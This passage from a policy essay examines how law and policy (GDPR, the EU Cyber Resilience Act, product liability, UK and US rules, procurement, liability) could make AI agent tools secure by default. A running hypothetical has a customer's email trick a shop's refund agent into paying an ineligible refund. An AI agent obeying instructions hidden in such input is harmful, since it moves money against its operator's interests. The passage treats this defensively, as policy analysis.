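The strongest objection to the claim about speed is that the law bound builders before agent tools spread. A company that leaks its customers' addresses can't escape data protection law by blaming an agent or the unsafe default settings of the agent's framework.

The clearest example is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, more than six years before MCP's launch. It requires companies to secure personal data appropriately and, by default, to process only the data needed for each purpose. If the lamp shop had European customers, this second duty would cover its agent from the first day. Giving the agent access to every order the shop has ever received, when it needs only the one in dispute, might well breach that duty. The regulation places this duty on the shop, which decides how to use the data, but not on a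 framework's publisher, who may never see any of it.

Some sector rules are more detailed. In US health care, federal security rules have for two decades required organizations to record activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. A hospital therefore can't accept an MCP server's missing logs just because the protocol leaves logging to the implementer. The legal requirement existed before the tool did, and a default inherited from the tool doesn't override it.

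Regulators have also punished a maker for its defaults without waiting for a law about the product. In 2016, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with ASUS over its home routers. Every router had shipped with "admin" as both username and password, and a file-sharing feature had defaults that could open a customer's storage to anyone on the internet. The FTC relied on its general power against unfair and deceptive practices, and ASUS had to accept outside audits for 20 years. The case supports the objection, but it also shows how long enforcement can take, since the settlement came two years after attackers had reached thousands of customers' storage devices. Duball noticed that Trump left out the FTC when he named the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

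Product liability law would help the lamp shop less than its owner might expect. The EU's 2024 directive counts software as a product and gave member states until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It lets people claim for injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal files. It doesn't cover a business's purely financial losses, so the shop couldn't use it to recover money the agent paid to a fraudster. The directive also exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Lawyers could dispute whether that exemption covers a free SDK from a company that sells models. EU and UK product security laws deal with some defaults more directly.

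Negligence law doesn't automatically accept common practice as reasonable care. In 1932, a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm. Neither tug had a working radio that could have warned the crew, though few tug owners supplied one at the time. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. By the same reasoning, the lamp shop couldn't defend itself just by showing that most builders let refunds run without approval. A customer's lawyer could also use the six agencies' advice, although it isn't binding, as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

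Given these laws, tools have outrun regulation only in a narrow sense. General law may punish the shop afterwards, but it rarely sets a particular setting in advance, so the framework's default still applies. The law also falls mainly on the company that deploys the agent, even though the toolmaker makes the choice that affects thousands of such companies.

Even large toolmakers find it hard to judge how these laws apply to them. In documents for its planned share sale, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws might apply, according to Duball. Companies list every risk they can think of in such documents, so the warning isn't an admission that the law has a gap, but it does suggest that a small company would struggle to work out its own duties.

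Courts could clarify those duties. Duball reports a class action against OpenAI over a breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The plaintiffs argue that the breach violated a California law on computer access and fraud, and that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying the incident was autonomous. The case may show how far a developer is liable for what its own system does. But a ruling against OpenAI wouldn't settle whether the lamp shop or its framework's publisher should pay for a bad refund, because the case doesn't involve a customer who kept an SDK's default.

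## What policymakers could do with defaults

Legislators, regulators and government buyers can act on the default setting that would allow a bad refund before one is issued, whereas a court can decide who pays only after the money is gone. They could order companies to ship products that are secure by default, or to report and fix vulnerabilities. They could also attach conditions to government purchases, fund work on open standards and SDKs, require toolmakers to publish their defaults, or make toolmakers liable for harm.

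### Why act on toolmakers?

A regulator could easily contact the publishers of the leading agent frameworks, but it has no list of the companies that use them. If a publisher changes a default, new projects start with the new setting, and many existing ones get it when they update.

The change also requires little work from each builder. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a publisher spends 2,000 hours building a login that networked servers use unless somebody turns it off. If 20,000 builders would otherwise have spent five hours each adding their own, the default saves them 100,000 hours in total. In practice, many of those builders would never have added a login.

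The argument assumes that builders keep the new setting. Evidence from account security is encouraging. In 2021, Google turned on two-step verification for more than 150 million people without waiting for them to ask, and later reported that compromises of those accounts fell by half. Few Twitter users turned on the same protection when Twitter only recommended it. Google picked people who already had a backup way to log in, so the result may not apply to a safeguard that interrupts people all day.

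A better default can also move the problem elsewhere. After Microsoft announced that Office would block macros (small programs inside documents) in files from the internet, the security company Proofpoint found that attacks using macros had fallen by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same months, attackers used other kinds of file much more.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

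The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is the most direct legal attempt to change defaults. Makers of "products with digital elements", which include software, will have to sell them "with a secure by default configuration" and let users reset them to their original state. A maker and a business customer can agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. National authorities can fine a maker up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

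Several other requirements relate to the settings that agents inherit. Where they apply, a maker has to prevent unauthorized access, for example through a login. It also has to record relevant internal activity, such as access to data, and let the user opt out of this recording. Security updates should install automatically unless the user opts out.

The Act doesn't define "secure". Each maker assesses the risks of its product, including those from reasonably foreseeable use, and works out which requirements apply. The law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarizes the European Commission's July 2026 guidance, under which a maker has to measure its product against an appropriate level of security, not against its own tolerance for risk, its commercial strategy or its costs. A framework's publisher therefore couldn't defend an unsafe default just by showing that customers find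 the safer one annoying.

It is much less clear that the Act would require a refund tool to wait for approval. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. A refund agent that a hostile email can trick seems to have such a weakness, but one that misreads the returns policy by itself probably doesn't. This is an inference from the definitions. Regulators also cannot enforce the secure-by-default requirement before December 2027.

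### Which agent tools count as products

The Act covers software that a company supplies in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge, and that can connect to a device or network. Orrick explains that the user must also receive the software, for example by downloading it, and be able to run it. Software that runs on the supplier's machines for customers to use remotely is usually outside the Act. The readings below are inferences from the Act and from Orrick's summary, not official decisions:

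| Tool | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Coding agent that customers download and pay for | A product, together with the maker's cloud functions it needs to work |
| Hosted agent service | Usually outside |
| Vault software sold for customers to install | A product, possibly in a stricter category |
| Free open-source SDK from a company that sells models | Arguable |
| MCP's official SDKs | Probably outside the secure-by-default duty |
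| Refund agent that the lamp shop builds for itself | Outside, because the shop supplies it to nobody |

Vaults might face stricter checks because the European Union lists password managers and software for managing identities and privileged access as "important" products. Container runtimes, which many sandboxes depend on, are in a higher class of the same list. A coding agent doesn't become an important product just because it contains one of these.

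Because the EU's Cyber Resilience Act treats downloaded and hosted software differently, Anthropic's downloadable coding agent would need a secure default configuration, while Claude Managed Agents might not, even though its customers inherit far more of Anthropic's decisions. EU network security law covers medium-sized and large cloud providers, but it deals mainly with how they manage their own risks. Some companies object instead that the rules overlap. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission publishes final Cyber Resilience Act implementation guidance*, the guidance leaves some cloud services with duties under both laws.

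### Open-source projects and their stewards

Free open-source software is outside the Act's main duties unless its maker monetizes it. Charging for the software counts as monetizing it, and using it to earn money from something else can count too. OpenAI gives away its Agents SDK, and many builders use it to call models that OpenAI charges for. A regulator might see that as monetizing another service. OpenAI could answer that the SDK also works with its competitors' models.

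MCP's official SDKs are in a different position, because a fund under the nonprofit Linux Foundation now holds the project. The Act has lighter rules for an "open-source software steward", an organization that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. Hosting and governing a project can both count as support, so the foundation may well be MCP's steward. A steward must have a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities and, to the extent that it takes part in development, report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. It doesn't have to make the software secure by default, and authorities can't fine it.

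If that reading is right, the law doesn't directly cover the defaults that reach the most builders. It affects them only through companies that sell products containing the SDKs. These companies must take care that outside components don't compromise their products. A firm selling an MCP server for customers to install would therefore have to deal with a missing login itself, whatever the SDK does. This requirement wouldn't help the lamp shop, which would use the same SDK for its own server.

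National governments can't easily fill this gap. For matters the Act covers, a member state may not add its own security requirements for products on the EU market, although it can set stricter conditions for products it buys or uses itself.

### Dates, standards and amendments

The Cyber Resilience Act has been in force since December 2024, but most of it doesn't apply yet. Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and the main duties, including secure defaults, apply from 11 December 2027. The European Commission repeated both dates in July in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

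Some companies want more time or simpler rules. In February, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE asked the EU in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) to tie the Act's dates to the availability of technical standards. In October, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that member states had agreed a position on simplifying the EU's rules on data protection, privacy and cyber reporting. That position isn't law, because the European Parliament also has to agree to the final text.

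Products already on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the main duties unless their makers substantially modify them. Agent tools change so often that many could lose this exemption quickly. A new feature can count as a substantial modification if it changes what the product is for or raises the risk in a way the maker hadn't foreseen. But Orrick reports that even a substantial modification doesn't require the maker to bring the entire older product into compliance. A product might therefore keep an old permissive default alongside a new feature that complies.

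Standards will largely define what "secure" means. If a company follows a standard that the EU has formally listed for this purpose, authorities presume that its product meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first one to 18 November 2026, with more than 30 others in preparation. The first sets out general principles, and later ones will cover particular types of product. The Commission's examples include browsers, routers and password managers, but not agent frameworks. A publisher deciding whether a tool call should wait for approval may therefore have little more than general principles to guide it when the duty begins.

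It will be years before anyone can say whether the Act improved defaults. The Commission's first evaluation is due by 11 December 2030.

### Duties to report and fix vulnerabilities

Reporting is the part of the Act that already applies. A maker that learns of an attack on a vulnerability in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The maker must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Severe security incidents follow a similar schedule. ENISA runs the website for these reports, and Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, confirmed in September that it was live.

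The time limit for reporting starts when the maker has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that an attack has happened, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Makers don't have to report attacks they knew about before 11 September. The duty covers old products too, so it applies to a coding agent released in 2025.

Langflow's automatic login had let strangers in for months before IBM fixed it in July 2026. If the reporting duty had applied then, and if Langflow counts as a product, its maker would have had to warn the authorities and affected users within days of learning about a real attack. OX Security's report in January described a weakness but no attack, so it wouldn't have triggered the duty.

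From December 2027, makers will also have to fix vulnerabilities without delay and support most products for at least five years. The Act's definition of a vulnerability doesn't depend on what the maker intended. A company that calls an exploitable default "expected", as Anthropic did in its dispute with OX Security, might therefore still have to deal with it if the software is a product under the Act. This too is an inference from the text.

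Some evidence suggests that such lists and deadlines speed up repairs. In November 2021, the US cybersecurity agency CISA began publishing a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers were using, and it gave federal agencies deadlines to fix them. The security ratings company Bitsight found in 2024 that organizations fixed catalogued vulnerabilities in a median of 174 days, compared with 621 days for other vulnerabilities. CISA lists flaws that deserve urgent attention anyway, so the catalogue can't account for the whole difference. CISA's deadlines also apply to users of software, unlike the EU's duties, which apply to its makers.

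For agents, the reports may be most useful as evidence of how much harm unsafe tools have caused, which nobody knows. ENISA has to analyze trends in the reports every two years, with the first analysis due by September 2028. The reports would be more helpful if they recorded whether the victim had kept the default settings, but the Act doesn't require that.

### The UK password ban and the US Secure by Design pledge

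The United Kingdom chose a much narrower rule. Since 29 April 2024, companies selling connected consumer devices there must give each device its own password or have the user choose one. They must also publish a way to report security flaws and the minimum period for which they will supply security updates. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

An inspector can test the password rule by buying two cameras of the same model and comparing them, without anyone first having to agree on what "secure" means. This clarity comes with a narrow scope, because the law covers devices but not software sold separately, so it doesn't apply to agent SDKs.

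The measured effect is modest. In an annual survey for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, the share of device makers with a public way to report flaws rose from about a quarter in 2023 to a little over a third in 2024. The survey covers makers worldwide, including some that don't sell in the UK, and it concerns the reporting rule, not the password rule. The effect on attacks is harder to isolate because California introduced a similar password rule in 2020 and older devices stay in use for years.

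In the United States, CISA launched its voluntary Secure by Design pledge in May 2024 with 68 software companies, and more than 200 others later joined. They agreed to try to make measurable progress within a year on seven goals, such as reducing default passwords and increasing the use of multi-factor authentication. The pledge applies to cloud services as well as installed software, so it includes hosted products that the Cyber Resilience Act usually does not cover, but companies face no penalty if they do nothing.

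Amazon Web Services, one of the first companies to sign the pledge, reported that customers turned on multi-factor authentication for more than 750,000 of their most powerful accounts between April and October 2024. That was a large change, but AWS had announced in 2023, before the pledge existed, that it planned to require this protection. Companies also report their own progress and choose how to measure it, so we can't tell how much of it the pledge caused.

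An agent version of the UK rule could ban SDKs that create a networked server anyone can call unless the operator has explicitly made the server public. Padilla proposed nearly the same thing to MCP's maintainers as a voluntary change, but didn't suggest making it law.

### Government purchasing

A government can also refuse to buy products with unsafe defaults. In 2007, the White House budget office told federal agencies to adopt standard Windows security settings that built on work by the Air Force. It also suggested contract terms requiring suppliers to show that their software worked with those settings. Programs that needed administrator rights to run became harder to sell to the government. Air Force officials credited the common settings with faster security updates, although the Air Force was centralizing its computer management at the same time.

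A purchasing office could require suppliers to deliver agent products with logins turned on, permissions kept narrow and approval required for payments. The Cyber Resilience Act already requires member states to consider its security requirements when they buy products it covers. Government buyers can go further than the Act and change their terms without new legislation.

Policymakers can also drop purchasing conditions easily. After a 2021 executive order, US agencies had to collect statements from suppliers confirming that they followed secure development practices. In January 2026, the budget office withdrew that requirement and let each agency decide. The statements covered how a company developed its software, so a supplier could sign one honestly and still ship a permissive default.

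Government purchasing conditions help the lamp shop only if a supplier makes the government's version its standard one. The supplier could instead sell agencies a stricter edition and leave the ordinary download unchanged. If an SDK is free, there may be no seller to negotiate with.

### Public money for standards and SDKs

Governments can fund the open-source projects that the Act mostly exempts. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, for example, has paid for maintenance of widely used components such as Log4j, a logging tool whose 2021 vulnerability affected companies worldwide. A similar grant could pay MCP's SDK teams to build and maintain a login that is on by default, which would save builders much of the work of adding their own.

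The most encouraging precedent is Let's Encrypt, a mostly privately funded nonprofit service that began giving websites free certificates for encrypted connections in 2015 and automated the tedious setup. In Firefox's data, the share of page loads with encryption rose from about 40% that year to more than 80% by 2020. Browsers had also started to label unencrypted sites "not secure", so free certificates don't explain the whole rise. Still, the rise suggests that operators adopt a safeguard more readily when someone removes the work of setting it up.

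The EU has also funded compliance work. *Eclipse Foundation Releases Free Toolkit to Help SMEs Prepare* (Loungou, 2026) announced free tools from one such project that help small companies identify their software components, deal with vulnerabilities and prepare documents for the Cyber Resilience Act. The tools could save a small framework publisher a good deal of time, but they don't change the settings its users inherit.

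The Act also lets the Commission set up voluntary security checks for open-source software. Public bodies or companies that use the software could pay for them, which would help an SDK whose maintainers can't afford an audit. But a funder can't make a project accept a change. For example, MCP's Lead Maintainers could veto a new default even if a government had paid for the code.

### Published statements of defaults

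A weaker rule would let toolmakers keep their defaults but make them disclose those defaults in a standard form. For an agent framework, a useful statement might fit on one page and would list which actions run without approval, what the process can reach, where credentials go, who can call a networked tool, what the system logs, and what outside code it downloads. This format is a suggestion based on the lamp shop's six questions, not an existing proposal.

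The Cyber Resilience Act requires a product's instructions to cover its security properties, the steps needed for secure use, and foreseeable misuse that could lead to significant risks. If other makers will build the product into their own, they must also get the information they need to comply. But a maker could meet all these requirements in a long manual without listing the product's defaults in one place.

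Since 2020, Singapore has labeled connected devices with one of four security levels. A label can help a customer compare two cameras in a shop, but the lamp shop's programmer chose a framework without comparing security settings. Labels can also be wrong, so somebody would have to test their claims. Researchers who checked the privacy labels in Apple's app store found many that didn't match what the apps did, and Michael and Roesner found a similar mismatch in a chatbot's approval setting.

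Disclosures of default settings would be especially useful to professional buyers and auditors, who compare products for a living and could ask a supplier to explain a poor default. Coding agents might also read them. If a programmer asked for a framework that holds payments for approval, an agent could search a machine-readable list instead of guessing from documentation.

### Liability for toolmakers

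In its March 2023 cybersecurity strategy, the Biden administration proposed making software companies liable when they fail to take reasonable precautions. The proposal would have shielded companies from this liability if they followed recognized secure practices. The administration also argued that responsibility shouldn't fall on the open-source developer of a component in someone else's commercial product. Congress didn't pass such a law.

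In a 2024 paper for Lawfare, the lawyer Jim Dempsey suggested how a software liability standard might work. It would set a minimum with a short list of well-known dangerous features, and a company would be liable if its product contained any of them. For more complicated flaws, a company could defend itself by showing that it had followed good development practices. An unauthenticated network server might belong on such a list, though this is an inference from Dempsey's approach.

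The EU's product liability directive and the Cyber Resilience Act could reinforce each other. Under the directive, if a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage a person suffered, the court presumes that the product is defective. A breach of the Act's secure-by-default duty might therefore make a consumer's case easier to prove. According to the Act's recitals, a maker could also be liable for damage caused by a lack of security updates.

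The directive still wouldn't cover the lamp shop's own loss. Contracts limit other claims, since open-source licenses usually disclaim all warranties. There is little evidence yet on whether software liability makes products safer. Insurers got companies to adopt multi-factor authentication by making it a condition of their policies, rather than through lawsuits.

### Does the EU AI Act reach toolmakers?

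The AI Act applies mainly to companies that supply AI systems and general-purpose models, and to companies that use AI systems in their work. A narrower provision requires companies that supply tools or components for a "high-risk" AI system to agree in writing with that system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. Free and open-source tools are exempt unless they are general-purpose models.

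High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing whether people should get credit. Providers of such systems have to design them so that people can oversee and stop them. A company that built a hiring agent with a paid framework might need the publisher's help to add an approval step, but if it used an open-source SDK, it would have to add the step without that help. The lamp shop's refund agent doesn't appear to fall into any high-risk category, so the provision wouldn't apply to the tools used to build it.

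A toolmaker can also be a provider under the AI Act. The Act covers Anthropic because the company supplies models and complete agents as well as SDKs, but its duties as a model provider don't determine whether a tool call needs approval.

The EU revised some of these rules in 2026. Amendments that set fixed dates for the high-risk duties entered into force on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359) including cybersecurity requirements*. A further provision, on how the AI Act fits with the Cyber Resilience Act, became applicable on 2 August, according to its *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*. The two laws already overlapped, because under the Cyber Resilience Act a high-risk AI product that meets that Act's security requirements, and documents this properly, also counts as meeting the AI Act's.

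### Three levers and two failures

Suppose a customer's email persuades the lamp shop's agent to refund a $400 order that doesn't qualify. Suppose also that, in a separate incident, a company uses an SDK's one-line setup to put an internal MCP server online, and a stranger copies its customer records. Zhou and colleagues found a server much like this one. The outcomes below are predictions, because nobody has tested these policies on agents.

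A secure-by-default duty that covered SDKs would probably have prevented the second failure. The server would have refused every call until the company set up a login or declared the server public. Anyone who knew the records were private would have had a clear reason to stop before declaring it public. An impatient developer could still have done so to get the server working, but that mistake is harder to make than leaving an insecure default unchanged.

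The same duty might not have prevented the refund. A framework can't detect from a custom function's code that it moves real money, and if it held every tool call for approval, the programmer would soon turn approvals off. A better design would not let the agent start until the programmer had marked each tool as safe to run without approval or as needing it. Johnson and Goldstein's organ donation experiment gives some reason for hope, since most people chose to donate when they had to choose without a default. Even if the refund tool required approval, the shop's employees would still have to notice that the refund was wrong.

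A published statement of defaults would probably not have changed either outcome. The lamp shop's programmer ignored the settings page and would likely have ignored the statement too. The second company might have done better if its security staff reviewed new tools, but a one-line setup makes it easy to put a server online without telling them.

Liability would come too late to stop the refund. Data protection law already gives the company a reason to be careful with the copied records, yet the company left the server open. Liability could have made a difference if it had fallen on the SDK's publisher and led the publisher to make the setup command secure by default beforehand.

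### Objections to regulating defaults

Users may switch safeguards off, and they do when a safeguard interrupts them, as experienced users of Claude Code did with manual approval. This is a good reason to choose defaults that people rarely notice. For example, the login on the lamp shop's refund server causes little trouble once an employee has logged in, and a key that permits only refunds causes none while the agent does its job. When a safeguard is on by default, switching it off also leaves a record that somebody decided to do so, and an auditor or insurer can ask about that decision.

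Rules may lock in immature designs. For example, MCP's maintainers recommended automatic client registration in March 2025 and later deprecated it. If legislators had passed a law that spring, it might have made automatic registration compulsory. Legislators can reduce this risk by requiring a result, such as no anonymous access unless the operator chooses it, and leaving the method to standards that experts can revise. But companies then have to wait for those standards to learn what the law means, as they are now doing in the EU. A simple ban, like the UK's on shared passwords, avoids most of that delay if legislators can find a practice that is as clearly bad.

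Regulation may favor large vendors. A model company can pay lawyers to prepare risk assessments and send engineers to standards meetings, while a start-up selling an agent framework may have neither. The EU offers small makers some relief by not fining them for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline, and the Commission's guidance includes 67 practical examples, with particular attention to small companies. These measures don't remove the fixed cost of documenting a product. The best answer is to require something simple, such as shipping a server with its login turned on. That takes far less work than proving compliance with a long list of requirements, and a regulator can check it from the outside.

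Rules on defaults may burden volunteers. The Cyber Resilience Act mostly avoids this, since it doesn't cover people who publish free software without monetizing it. Companies that find a flaw in an open-source component must report it to the maintainers and share any fix they develop. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy complains that the Commission left unclear whether organizations that give only incidental support count as stewards. The exemptions also mean that the secure-by-default duty doesn't cover the most widely copied code. Paying maintainers to improve that code would be fairer than threatening them with fines, and probably more effective.

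A shared default can spread the same error to everyone who uses it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The EU favors automatic security updates, which could spread a mistake just as quickly, although users must be able to postpone them or opt out, and makers should separate security fixes from new features where they can. However, builders who copy an insecure example already share its errors, and nobody can update all of their copies at once. A publisher can correct a mistake in a shared default for everyone who installs the next version. Regulators can limit the remaining risk by requiring servers to check their callers while letting SDKs use different code to do it.
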